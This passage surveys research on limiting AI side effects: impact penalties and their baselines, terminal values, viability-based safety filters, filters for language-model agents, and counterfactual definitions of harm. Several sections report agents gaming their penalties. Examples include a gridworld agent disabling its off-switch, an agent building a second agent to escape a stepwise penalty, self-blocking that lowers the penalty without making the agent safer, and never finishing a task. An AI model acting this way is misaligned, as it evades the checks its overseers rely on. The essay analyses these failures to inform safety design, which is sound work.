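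The red light and conveyor belt examples favour different baselines. Under the last-step baseline, the agent receives the penalty for an effect once, when it sets the effect in motion, and nothing it does later changes that penalty. It therefore leaves a rescued vase alone, but it also doesn't brake for the pedestrian. Under inaction since the start, the agent receives a penalty only for differences that actually appear, and for as long as they last. It can reduce the penalty by preventing or removing a difference, so it brakes for the pedestrian but also puts the vase back on the belt.

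Braking, closing the door and returning the vase to the belt are all forms of offsetting. Each brings the world closer to how it would have been without the agent, so a comparison with that world can't be used to distinguish good offsetting from bad. Offsetting is bad when it undoes what the task was meant to achieve, as returning the rescued vase to the belt does. Closing the door is fine because opening it was only a means of getting to the store.

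Vika therefore proposes comparing with inaction since the start and relying on the task reward to protect the intended effects. In the conveyor belt task, the agent would earn a reward in every state where the vase is intact, rather than a single reward for lifting it off the belt. If the agent earns 1 per step for an intact vase and the penalty is 0.5, keeping the vase safe yields 0.5 per step and letting it break yields nothing.

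Krakovna and colleagues also recommended this baseline in 2020, although the last-step baseline had performed best in their experiments two years earlier. They argue that a reward function can't be expected to list everything the agent should avoid, but that specifying which effects belong to the task is part of specifying what the agent should do.

### What the proposal assumes

The task reward has to cover every intended effect for as long as the effect matters. Suppose a medical system earns its reward when a patient leaves hospital cured, and nothing for the patient's health afterwards. Without the system the patient would have stayed ill, so the penalty treats their continued health as a side effect and gives the system a reason to let the illness return. The reward also has to exceed the penalty for as long as the effect matters, so someone has to set the two on a common scale.

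If the designer can't write such a reward, Vika suggests restarting the baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. After the agent earns its reward for rescuing the vase, the new baseline starts with the vase already off the belt. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements. If the driving agent also earned a reward for reaching cruising speed, the baseline would restart with the car already heading for the pedestrian, and braking would again count as a departure from the baseline.

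Changing the baseline doesn't extend the comparison past the end of the task either. If the episode ends when the agent reaches the store, before the wind knocks over the vase, the vase is still intact at the last comparison. Vika's restarting version therefore needs inaction rollouts at each restart and from the final state. How much later harm counts then depends again on how long those rollouts run.

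The proposal also requires a prediction of how the world would have developed without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase on 10% of visits. The agent should let the person break the vase on those visits and avoid breaking it on the others. Comparing the result with the average outcome can't distinguish these cases, so the designer needs to know what would have happened on the particular visit. A simulator can replay the visit with the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do this outside a simulator.

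Over longer periods, the two worlds grow more different whatever the agent does. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that any action moves some particles, and the differences compound with time. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who has apricots instead of biscuits and changes the result of a very close election. They don't want this to count as high impact, because any number of small events could have decided such an election, so they compare what an observer could have predicted in advance.

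One of their measures describes the world by millions or billions of rough quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and tests whether switching on the AI changes their probabilities. Another is based on whether an ideal observer, given data about the world perhaps 50 years later, could tell that the AI had ever been on. This second measure covers far more time than any rollout in the experiments, but nobody could calculate it exactly. A rough version could also miss real harm, such as a pollutant that causes a few extra deaths a year that are hard to distinguish from deaths with other causes.

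They also face the problem of intended effects, because useful advice from an AI changes the world and a strict penalty would forbid it. They suggest exempting the content of the AI's message from the penalty. The penalty would still block other routes of influence, but they acknowledge that the message could be very dangerous. A task reward that protects intended effects has the same problem, since a cure or a new road can cause harm years later.

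### When the agent's options stand in for harm

Relative reachability and attainable utility measure what the agent could do, and this creates problems that changing the baseline can't remove. Armstrong (2020), in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, argues that such penalties make an agent inconsistent over time, meaning it would give up reward now to restrict its later choices.

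In his example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button. The penalty tracks the robot's ability to reach a red button, which it has no reason to press. The direct route to the blue button is eight squares long but passes within three squares of the red one. If pressing the red button would be worth 1 and γ is 0.9, being able to reach it is worth 0.48 from seven squares away and 0.73 from three. Approaching the red button adds 0.25 to the penalty, and moving away again adds more. A detour of 46 squares keeps the robot at least seven squares from the red button but delays its reward.

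Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for a fixed number of turns, incurring one penalty. If reaching the red button requires a move south, the robot can't press it until the block ends, wherever it walks in the meantime. Its steps no longer change what it could achieve, so it takes the direct route without further penalty. It was never going to move south, so the block changes the penalty without making its behaviour safer.

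Armstrong first makes the argument about the last-step baseline, then shows that it also works for the other two. Switching to a baseline of inaction since the start would therefore fix the red-light problem but not this one. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that the last-step baseline also has a problem of its own, because an agent can completely undermine any penalty that uses it by building a second agent. Once the second agent is running, its actions are part of what would happen if the first did nothing.

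Attainable utility can also miss harm that happens far away. In a comment on Vika's essay, Turner asks how it would penalise breaking vases on the other side of the planet. Those vases don't affect what the agent could achieve, so breaking them doesn't change the penalty. He thinks that penalising such effects would require information about which things in the world matter, although he considers impact measures mainly a way to stop AI systems from seeking power. Harm in the distant future can go unpenalised for the same reason. If a factory's waste reaches a village's wells after 20 years, the villagers lose options, but the agent that ran the factory may lose none.

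### From gridworlds to language models

In an early set of experiments in 2019, Turner and colleagues tested several versions of their penalty in five gridworlds, which are simple games on a small board of squares. The version with the last-step baseline and rollouts passed all five tests. Without rollouts, the agent disabled its off-switch, as their calculation had predicted. When the baseline was inaction since the start, the agent put a rescued vase back on the belt. These results support the explanation of why each baseline fails, but the agents with rollouts had perfect models of their gridworlds. The tests also never required an agent to start a harmful process and then stop it, so they didn't show whether the method could handle the red light example.

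Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, tried a related penalty on language models playing text adventures from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which tests whether an agent behaves ethically while pursuing its goals. At each step the game offers about five actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores how useful each one is, and five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, score it on concerns such as harm and honesty. The penalty for action a is

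Δ(s, a) = sum over i of |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is the baseline action. The games have no option to do nothing, so a₀ is the available action with the fewest ethical violations. The agent picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λΔ.

Choosing the weight λ by hand is risky. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that someone who lowers the weight gradually might spend a million steps with an AI that does nothing, and then pass straight over the safe range on the next. Overman and Bayati adjust it automatically after every action:

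new λ = λ + η(loss − α)

Here the loss is the number of avoidable violations, α is the rate the designer will tolerate and η scales each adjustment to λ. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, a step with one violation raises λ by 0.09 and a step with none lowers it by 0.01. The table shows average results from ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

| Setting | Violations | Reward in the game |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
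| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0.0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about two-fifths with no clear loss of reward, but the strictest reduced reward by about a quarter. A separate call to Sonnet counted the violations, so the results depend partly on that model's judgement.

This baseline would handle the red light better than a do-nothing baseline would. At s₁, braking leads to the fewest violations, so driving on would count as departing from the baseline. But this works only if the model that counts violations detects the danger before the car reaches the crossing. The method runs no rollouts, and a later consequence affects the penalty only if an overseer's score accounts for it. The game results therefore provide little evidence about delayed harm.

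Overman and Bayati extend their mathematical guarantee to losses that are discovered late. If every loss becomes known within D steps, the upper limit on the average loss after t steps rises by D/(t + 1). A delay of 1,000 steps adds about 0.1 to that limit after 10,000 steps, equal to the whole tolerated rate in the middle setting. The guarantee also requires a baseline action that causes no loss and someone who eventually reports every loss. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that such reports are sparse in many real settings. They also don't consider the guarantee well suited to very rare catastrophes, because it limits an average.

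## Can the state of the world after the task be made part of the objective?

Economists who plan over a fixed period have a standard way to keep a plan from running everything down at the end. They add a *salvage value*, which is a score for whatever stock remains when the period is over. A haulage firm with a ten-year plan, for example, counts the resale price of its lorries in year ten. It then has a reason to keep servicing them near the end, as long as the work adds more to that price than it costs. With a salvage value S, the objective becomes

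G = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_H + S(final state)

S changes the best plan only if it is large enough. Suppose the person who spreads a stock of 100 over ten periods gets a benefit of ln c from spending c in one period, so a little more spending adds 1/c per unit. If each leftover unit is worth 0.2, the best plan spends 5 per period and leaves 50 at the end, because spending more than 5 in a period would add less than 0.2 per unit. If each leftover unit is worth 0.1 or less, the best plan still leaves nothing.

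A lorry's market price reflects what its next owner can do with it, but a room with a broken vase or a repository without tests usually has no such price. The designer of an AI system therefore needs another way to score what the system leaves behind.

### Scoring the tasks that remain possible

Krakovna and colleagues proposed a score in 2020 based on the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else later in the same place. If the agent breaks the vase, nobody can put flowers in it. Their agent therefore earns an extra reward for how well it could carry out a future task that it doesn't yet know. Each possible task is to reach one particular state of the world. A task that would take N steps is worth γᴺ, and an impossible one is worth 0. The extra reward in state s is

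r_aux(s) = β × D(s) × sum over i of F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

where F(i) is the probability of task i, Vᵢ(s) is its expected value from state s, and β sets how much future tasks count compared with the current one. D(s) is 1 when the current task is over and 1 − γ at every earlier step.

The factor D comes from interpreting γ as the probability that the current task continues for another step, so the next task begins with probability 1 − γ. The factor also makes the agent indifferent to delay. An agent that waits forever in one state receives the value of that state multiplied by (1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 1, the same as it would have received for finishing there.

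To calculate the reward, the algorithm samples possible tasks at each step and simulates the best route from the current state to each goal. It averages the discounted results, multiplies the average by β and D, and adds this to the ordinary reward. Krakovna and colleagues treat every state as an equally likely goal and pick the largest β at which the agent still completes its current task.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent earns 1 for reaching its goal. A quick route takes 4 steps and breaks a vase, while a careful route takes 5 and doesn't. Two future tasks are equally likely. One needs the vase and would take 3 steps from the goal, and the other would take 2 steps whatever happens to the vase. Ignoring the small terms collected along the way, the two routes score

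quick: 0.9⁴ × (1 + β × ½ × 0.9²) = 0.656 + 0.266β

careful: 0.9⁵ × (1 + β × ½ × (0.9³ + 0.9²)) = 0.590 + 0.454β

The careful route wins once β exceeds about 0.35. If fewer of the possible tasks needed the vase, β would have to be larger.

Because the future task starts where the current one stopped, the score can include damage that appears only after the agent has finished. However, the score measures what the agent could achieve if it started the future task immediately. Suppose the agent leaves behind a tank that will leak in 30 steps. If every task that needs clean ground takes fewer than 30 steps, the leak doesn't lower the score. The leak does lower the score for longer tasks, but those tasks have less weight, so harm still counts for less the later it appears.

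### Filtering out interference

This reward also creates an incentive to interfere with other people. In the sushi restaurant, the agent can keep every future task involving the dish possible by taking it before the customer eats it.

Krakovna and colleagues say an agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the reward for the current task set to zero, some policy earns more of the extra reward than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. They show how easily this happens in a world with two states, which moves from the first to the second by default and can never go back. The agent can stop the change and keep both states within reach. With γ = 0.9, it gains by doing so unless a task in the second state is at least ten times as likely as one in the first.

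Their remedy adds an imaginary second agent. It starts from the state the world would have reached if the real agent had followed the baseline since the beginning, a choice of baseline with the strengths and weaknesses already described for impact penalties. Both agents head for the same goal, and the reward arrives only when the slower one gets there. If they need N and N′ steps, the task is worth

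γ to the power of max(N, N′)

If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the second agent can never complete a task that needs it. The real agent therefore gets no reward for such tasks and has no reason to touch the dish. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic world no policy gets more filtered reward than the baseline policy. The proof doesn't cover worlds with chance events.

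Because of the filter, the agent also gets no credit for preventing harm it didn't cause. If a pipe was going to burst and flood the room, tasks that need a dry room have no value, so the agent gains nothing by turning off the water. Krakovna and colleagues intend this, since they don't count bad outcomes that would happen by default as side effects of the agent.

The experiments used five gridworlds. In the box world, the agent has to push a box out of its way, either to the side or into a corner, where it gets stuck. The coin puzzles are based on Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes. The table gives the average number of unwanted events per episode, meaning interference in the sushi world and side effects in the others.

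| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no filter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, exact, with filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, learned, no filter | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, learned, with filter | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

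Pushing the box in either direction makes the starting state unreachable, so the agent in the second row loses its extra reward anyway and takes the shortest route. The future-task agent pushes the box to the side because some later tasks involve moving it.

The exact method ran out of memory on the largest puzzle, which has three boxes and three coins. The learned version, which estimates the values with a small neural network, was less reliable. These 2020 results show that the filter works as the theory predicts, but the method needs to sample and evaluate future tasks, which is much harder for a codebase or a city than for a small board.

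### Scoring what the state is worth to others

The future-task reward depends on the agent's own abilities. A robot that navigates by radar loses nothing if it leaves the lights broken, although the people who come in after it can't see. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, score the final state by what it is worth to whoever acts next. On the step that ends its task, the agent receives

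α₁ × r + γ × α₂ × sum over V of P(V) × V(final state)

Here r is the agent's ordinary reward, each V is a value function that gives the return somebody can expect from a state, and P(V) is the probability that this value function is the relevant one. The *caring coefficients* α₁ and α₂ weight the agent's own reward and other people's prospects. Without discounting, Krakovna and colleagues' unfiltered reward is the special case in which every V belongs to the agent.

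In one test, two agents use a workshop one after the other. Each has to build a box, which requires wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. With α₂ = 0, the first agent leaves with the key and the second can't build anything. With a small positive α₂, the first agent returns the key before leaving. As α₂ rises further, it leaves the key close to the door where the second agent will enter and brings in extra wood, losing 12 points by doing so. The agents' combined reward peaks at a middle value of α₂, because beyond that the first agent gives up more reward than the second gains.

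In a related version, both agents work at the same time, and the first gets a share of the second's reward as the second earns it, rather than a score at the end.

| Weight on the second agent | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so giving the second agent's reward a weight just above 1/90 in the first agent's objective is enough to make the first agent return it. Many side effects are probably like this one, in that the agent could avoid serious harm to others by giving up very little reward but has no incentive to.

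An agent that cares about one person can harm another. In a second example from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, an agent's shortest route runs through a garden, and the owner loses 20 points each time anyone walks through it. An agent that cares a little about the owner takes a longer path. An agent with a caring coefficient of 10 gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer path too.

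The designer can also change how the agent combines the value functions. Scoring the final state by the person who fares worst guards against rare disasters. The designer can instead replace V(final state) with the smaller of V(final state) and V(starting state), so the agent loses reward for making someone worse off but gains none for making them better off. In one test, several agents want to play with a doll. When the first agent is scored on the average, it leaves the doll close to most of the others. When it gets no credit for improvements, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving the doll would put it further from one of them.

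A terminal value of this kind accounts only for what its value functions cover. If V covers only the next worker's shift, it leaves out lung damage that a solvent causes over ten years. It also leaves out harm to anyone missing from the distribution, however soon that harm occurs. The designer has therefore moved the limits in time and causal reach from the task reward into V, where they may be easier to overlook. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues say they haven't addressed how to obtain realistic value functions. They also note that different people's returns may be on very different scales.

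### An agent that never finishes

If the agent receives the terminal value only when it finishes, it may score higher by never finishing. Suppose it loses 1 point per step, γ is 0.9, both caring coefficients are 1, and the best final state it can reach has a value of −20 to the others. Finishing on the next step scores −1 − 0.9 × 20 = −19. Working forever scores −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −10, which is better for the agent even though in this model the others can't start until the agent finishes.

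Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen under three conditions: rewards aren't discounted, the agent's own reward is negative at every step, and some policy is certain to finish from any starting point. An endless run then adds up to minus infinity, while finishing gives a finite score. In the example, finishing on the next step scores −21 without discounting, and each further step of delay lowers the score by another point unless it improves the final state.

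These conditions are restrictive. A customer-service agent that earns a point for every solved problem doesn't meet them, because it can collect points indefinitely. The result also doesn't establish how soon the agent will finish. A fixed time limit would remove the agent's choice of when to finish, but the agent might then leave work half done. Krakovna and colleagues' factor D avoids the problem differently, by scoring the state at every step so that waiting is worth exactly as much as finishing.

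### Forbidding states from which harm is unavoidable

A large enough task reward can outweigh any finite terminal value. If the agent in the vase example earned 10 for reaching its goal instead of 1, β would have to exceed about 3.5 for the careful route to score higher. A *terminal constraint* rules out this trade by requiring every plan to end in a state from which harm can be avoided indefinitely. The idea comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and processes.

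The designer first lists the states that must never occur, such as a collision. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) defines the *viability kernel* as the set of states from which the system can avoid all of these failures at all times. From any state outside the kernel, the system will eventually fail whatever it does. In robotics, *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) uses that term for states from which every possible future path leads to a crash.

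Braking shows why a planner has to treat such states as already dangerous. A vehicle travelling at speed v with maximum deceleration a needs a distance of

v² / 2a

to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and 5 m/s², that is 400/10 = 40 metres. Suppose an obstacle that the car can't steer around blocks the road 30 metres ahead. A planner that looks one second into the future sees no crash, because the car covers only 20 metres in that time at constant speed and 17.5 metres with full braking. But the crash is already unavoidable. Even if the car brakes at once, it hits the obstacle after two seconds at 10 metres per second.

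Suppose the obstacle is now 45 metres away, and the planner must end every one-second plan in a state from which the car can still stop in time. If the car keeps its speed, it will cover 20 metres and need another 40 to stop, or 60 in total, so the planner rejects that plan. If it brakes, it will cover 17.5 metres, slow to 15 metres per second and need another 22.5 metres to stop, or 40 in total, so the planner accepts. The planner still plans only one second ahead, but it brakes in time because the constraint rules out plans that would leave the car unable to stop before the obstacle.

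A longer horizon would also work here. In *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, Fraichard (2007) notes that among stationary obstacles a planner only needs to look ahead for as long as the vehicle takes to stop, which is four seconds in this example. But if a robot on a single track faces an object approaching at speed w, it has to stop and then reverse as fast as the object is approaching, so the distance it needs is (v + w)²/2a. With w = 10 metres per second, that distance rises from 40 metres to 90. Fraichard argues that with moving objects no finite horizon is safe in general, because an unavoidable collision can lie arbitrarily far in the future.

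Fraichard also checked the collision-avoidance methods used by several museum tour-guide robots and an automated wheelchair. Some treated moving people as stationary, and the wheelchair's method ignored collisions beyond a time limit. None of the methods could guarantee safety among moving people, yet the robots had worked in crowds without noticeable collisions. Fraichard conjectured that this was only because people got out of the way, and that the robots might have hit someone in a crowd of blind visitors. He didn't test this, but the possibility is a reason not to treat a good record as proof that a system looks far enough ahead.

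### How a safety filter works

A designer can enforce such a constraint without changing the system's objective. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe a *predictive safety filter* that sits between a learning algorithm and the machine it controls. At each step:

1. The learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The filter searches for a backup plan of N steps that starts as close as possible to the proposed action, breaks no constraint on the way and ends in a known safe set.
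3. If it finds such a plan, the machine carries out the plan's first action. This is the proposed action itself whenever that action is safe.
4. If it doesn't find one, the machine follows the rest of the last backup plan.
5. Once that plan has brought the machine into the safe set, a controller that is known to keep it there takes over until the filter finds a new plan.

The filter replaces every action that would leave the machine with no way back to a safe set of states. For a car, the safe set could be every state in which it is parked off the road. Because the machine can always return to safety, the learning algorithm can optimize any objective, including one that ignores crashes.

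The guarantee depends on an accurate model of how the machine responds, a complete list of forbidden states, and a safe set with a controller that works inside it. Wabersich and Zeilinger's full method allows for some error in the model by keeping predicted states further from the limits, but it then guarantees safety only with a chosen probability. Their later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), warns that even minor deviations from the assumed model can make the filter fail. It adds a recovery procedure that lets the system break the constraints temporarily while it steers back to where the original filter works. This addresses a weakness of hard constraints. With the obstacle at 30 metres, no permitted plan exists, so a constraint alone can't distinguish a crash at 10 metres per second from one at 20.

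Finding the dangerous states is also difficult. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a small plane flying into a network of caves. Every state inside the caves may be doomed, along with every state outside from which the plane can't avoid the entrance. He writes that no practical method can accurately decide whether a given state is doomed. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* reports that safety can be guaranteed for all time in two special cases, but not in general.

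Strict avoidance can also make a machine useless. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues point out in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that in crowds, so many states could lead to an unavoidable collision that a robot has to stop and wait too often. They instead estimate the probability of a collision and let the robot accept some risk.

Control theory usually assumes that the controller stays in charge. In the example with the obstacle at 45 metres, the car ends its one-second plan at 15 metres per second, which is safe only if something keeps braking. An AI agent often stops acting when its task ends. Its final state then has to be safe without further control, or somebody else has to be able and willing to take over. For the coding agent, a useful terminal constraint would require a copy of the deleted tests that the programmers know about and can restore themselves,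 because the agent may no longer be running to restore them.

### Filters for language-model agents

Several research groups have tried to apply these methods to agents built on language models. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposed filters for dialogue. In a hypothetical example, the filter changes an assistant's answer so that it specifies a microwave-safe bowl. It is hard to decide what should count as a failure. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) counts harmful responses, such as violent instructions, as failures and tries to detect from a model's internal state that it is heading towards one. This method looks further ahead than a check on each word, but only to the end of the text, so it leaves out what the reader does with it.

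Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, define failure by outcomes instead. Their *margin* measures how far the world is from failure. For a car, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and for a shopping agent it is the user's budget minus the total in the cart. The value of a state is

V = max over policies of (min over time of the margin)

V measures the closest the agent ever comes to failure if it does its best to stay away. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. Unlike a discounted sum of rewards, V gives a crash in an hour the same weight as a crash now, and no number of good steps can compensate for a crash.

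However, standard learning algorithms can't optimise this value directly, so Pandya and colleagues train with a discounted version:

Q = (1 − γ) × margin + γ × min(margin, best Q at the next step)

Discounting brings back some of the original problem. Suppose the margin stays at 1 until an unavoidable failure k steps later, when it drops to −1. Q is then 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, this is positive for any failure 69 or more steps away, so a filter that blocks only actions with a negative Q would let the agent continue. A γ closer to 1 moves this threshold further into the future but doesn't remove it.

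The filter, ReGuard, is a small Llama model with one billion parameters. It learned from simulated outcomes to recognise dangerous actions and replace them. In a driving simulation, each system was given a text description of the scene and chose whether to steer left, steer right or go straight.

| System steering the car | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with full access to the simulator's state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
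| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's safety ratings | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard still failed in nearly a fifth of the runs, so it lacks the theory's formal guarantees. It also overestimated its ability to recover. It classified only 56% of the actions from which its recovery policy went on to fail as unsafe.

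Pandya and colleagues found the same problem as in the braking example when they trained a monitor to detect only whether the next action would cause a failure. They paired it with a recovery policy that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it steered the whole way. The combination was not much safer than the unprotected agent, because the monitor usually raised the alarm too late for the policy to recover. Stopping the agent gave the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended there, whereas a real car would have kept moving.

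In the shopping test, the agent had to bring the cart under $50 and could remove at most five items before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts, compared with five for a Llama model with eight billion parameters. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without special training, so capable models may already handle familiar tasks of this kind. Eight carts are too few to support much more than that conclusion.

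The filter can also work by advising a person. In a third test, it gave spoken-style advice to another language model that played the driver. It intervened on 62% of steps, and the share of safe trips rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering action, so this tested whether it could persuade the driver, not find the right action. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a simulator with reliable information about harm, which many domains lack, and that each filter enforces one fixed definition of safety.

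Other work on tool-using agents focuses on irreversible actions. *POLAR* (2026) works out the steps that would reverse a tool call and shows them for inspection before anyone approves the call. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) builds a filter from an agent's past logs. Engineers describe the situation with a few true-or-false facts, such as whether a backup exists, and the method calculates an upper limit on the probability of irreversible harm. The limit holds, at a chosen level of confidence, for any agent that follows the filter, and the researchers tested one filter with a scripted agent and three open language models. However, the limit holds only if the chosen facts capture everything that affects what happens next. It also covers only harm within a bounded task and excludes any later consequence that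 isn't among the listed harms.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, argue that no method can completely guarantee the safety of agents that combine a language model with a general-purpose computer. They show that no algorithm can always predict whether such an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can make this prediction, but nobody knows an efficient general method. This result is about agents in general, so it doesn't prevent engineers from verifying a particular agent with a few well-understood tools.

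They also show that agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. For example, one agent might delete a project's tests only if an archive holds a copy, while another deletes old files from the archive only if the project still has the originals. Either rule alone preserves a copy, but if both agents check before either deletes, the tests are lost.

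## How is harm defined in causal terms, and over what stretch of time?

Impact penalties, terminal values and safety filters all require someone to decide what counts as harm. The most widely accepted definition in philosophy is the *comparative account*, under which an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. The comparison is with what would otherwise have happened, not with how well off the person was before, so a drug that slows a fatal illness doesn't harm a patient whose health keeps declining.

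*A Causal Analysis of Harm*, by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, discusses two problems that the philosopher Ben Bradley considered very serious for the account on which harming someone means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The first is *pre-emption*. In Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack didn't harm him. The second is *omission*. Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, although most people would say that Batman only failed to benefit him.

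Bradley concluded that philosophers should replace the notion of harm with better-behaved ones. Lawmakers still rely on it. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act uses "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times.

### A formula for harm

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns the comparative account into a formula. The designer picks a *default action* to compare other actions with, such as giving no treatment or following standard clinical practice. The default lets the formula separate harmful omissions from harmless ones. If the default is for Batman to keep his clubs, keeping them can't harm Robin, because the formula compares the act with itself. If Robin had already paid a shop for the clubs, the default would be to hand them over, and a clerk who kept them would harm him.

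When an agent takes an action and the outcome is y, the harm is

h = average over y* of max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

where U is the affected person's utility and y* is the outcome the default action would have produced for the same person. Nobody can be sure what y* would have been, so the formula averages over the possibilities, using what actually happened as evidence. The max keeps only the cases in which the default would have been better. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

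For example, suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, who are allergic to it. If the allergy is unrelated to who would have survived untreated, the treatments compare with no treatment as follows.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
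| Benefit: survive, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Harm: die, but would have survived untreated | 0% | 10% |

Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, which is 30 points for both treatments. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit. To make the agent *harm-averse*, they subtract the harm again with a weight λ:

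V = U − λh

With any positive λ, the agent prefers treatment 1.

Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution. In another of their examples, an assistant manages an $80 investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, however large the penalty, and a large enough penalty leads it to cancel the investment, because it treats losses from market swings like losses it caused. An assistant that penalises harm never cancels. It makes the trade if its harm aversion, λ, is above about 12, but below that it multiplies the investment by 20, so a small amount of harm aversion doesn't make it safe.

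### A slightly lower dose

Richens and colleagues also applied their objective to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a model, fitted to randomised trial data, that predicts how much a daily dose reduces the severity of a patient's symptoms. The default was a dose of zero, so the drug harms a patient if it leaves their symptoms worse than they would have been without it.

An agent that maximises average improvement chooses 19.3 mg a day, while an agent with λ = 100 chooses 17.3 mg. Compared with the 19.3 mg dose, giving up 0.2% of the improvement halves the expected harm, and giving up 2% reduces it by 90%.

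These figures are calculations from a simple model, and no patient received a dose because of them. The outcome is a single symptom score, so side effects that don't change it don't count as harm, and neither does anything that happens after the trials recorded the score.

### What outcomes alone can't reveal

Adding a larger penalty for deaths after treatment 2, without using counterfactuals, would not reliably prevent needless harm. Richens and colleagues call an objective *factual* if it depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome that actually occurred. Such a penalty is factual, as are most rewards and human ratings. They prove that for every factual objective, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which maximising that objective can be needlessly harmful, meaning that another action would cause less harm and have at least as much expected utility.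 The result holds even if the agent retrains after the change.

Different patterns of harm can produce identical statistics. Suppose drugs A and B each leave 80% of patients alive, and half would have survived untreated. Consider two possible worlds. In both, drug B kills 10% of all patients, who would otherwise have lived. In the first world, everyone who dies after taking drug A would have died anyway, so its harm is zero. In the second, all of them would have lived, so its harm is 20%. A factual objective depends only on the statistics, so it gives each drug the same score in both worlds. If it scores A higher, it selects the more harmful drug in the second world, and if it scores B higher, it does so in the first.

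The theorem requires a default and at least two other actions, and the best outcome of each action must be better than the worst outcome of any other. It doesn't show how often such changes happen in practice.

A harm-averse agent also has to know how often a treatment kills patients who would otherwise have lived. A trial can't measure this, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent has a causal model from which it can work this out. If it doesn't, they suggest using an upper limit on the harm. The share of patients harmed in this way can't exceed either the share who die after treatment or the share who would have survived without it. But this limit is 20% for both treatment 1 and treatment 2, so an agent that used it could no longer tell them apart.

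Outside observers of an AI system have a similar difficulty. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that even if a system acts on a causal model of the world, observers can't infer from its behaviour alone how much harm its decisions cause according to that model.

### A rival based on causation

Beckers and colleagues propose that an act harms someone if two conditions hold. First, the outcome must be worse for the person than a *default utility*, a level of well-being that whoever applies the definition must choose. Second, the act, rather than some alternative, must have caused that outcome rather than a better one.

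To test for causation, they imagine a different act while holding some other facts as they were. Batman died of a heart attack before the cannonball could kill him. If we hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill him and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack harmed him. Richens and colleagues handle such cases, known as pre-emption, by counting harm only along chosen causal paths.

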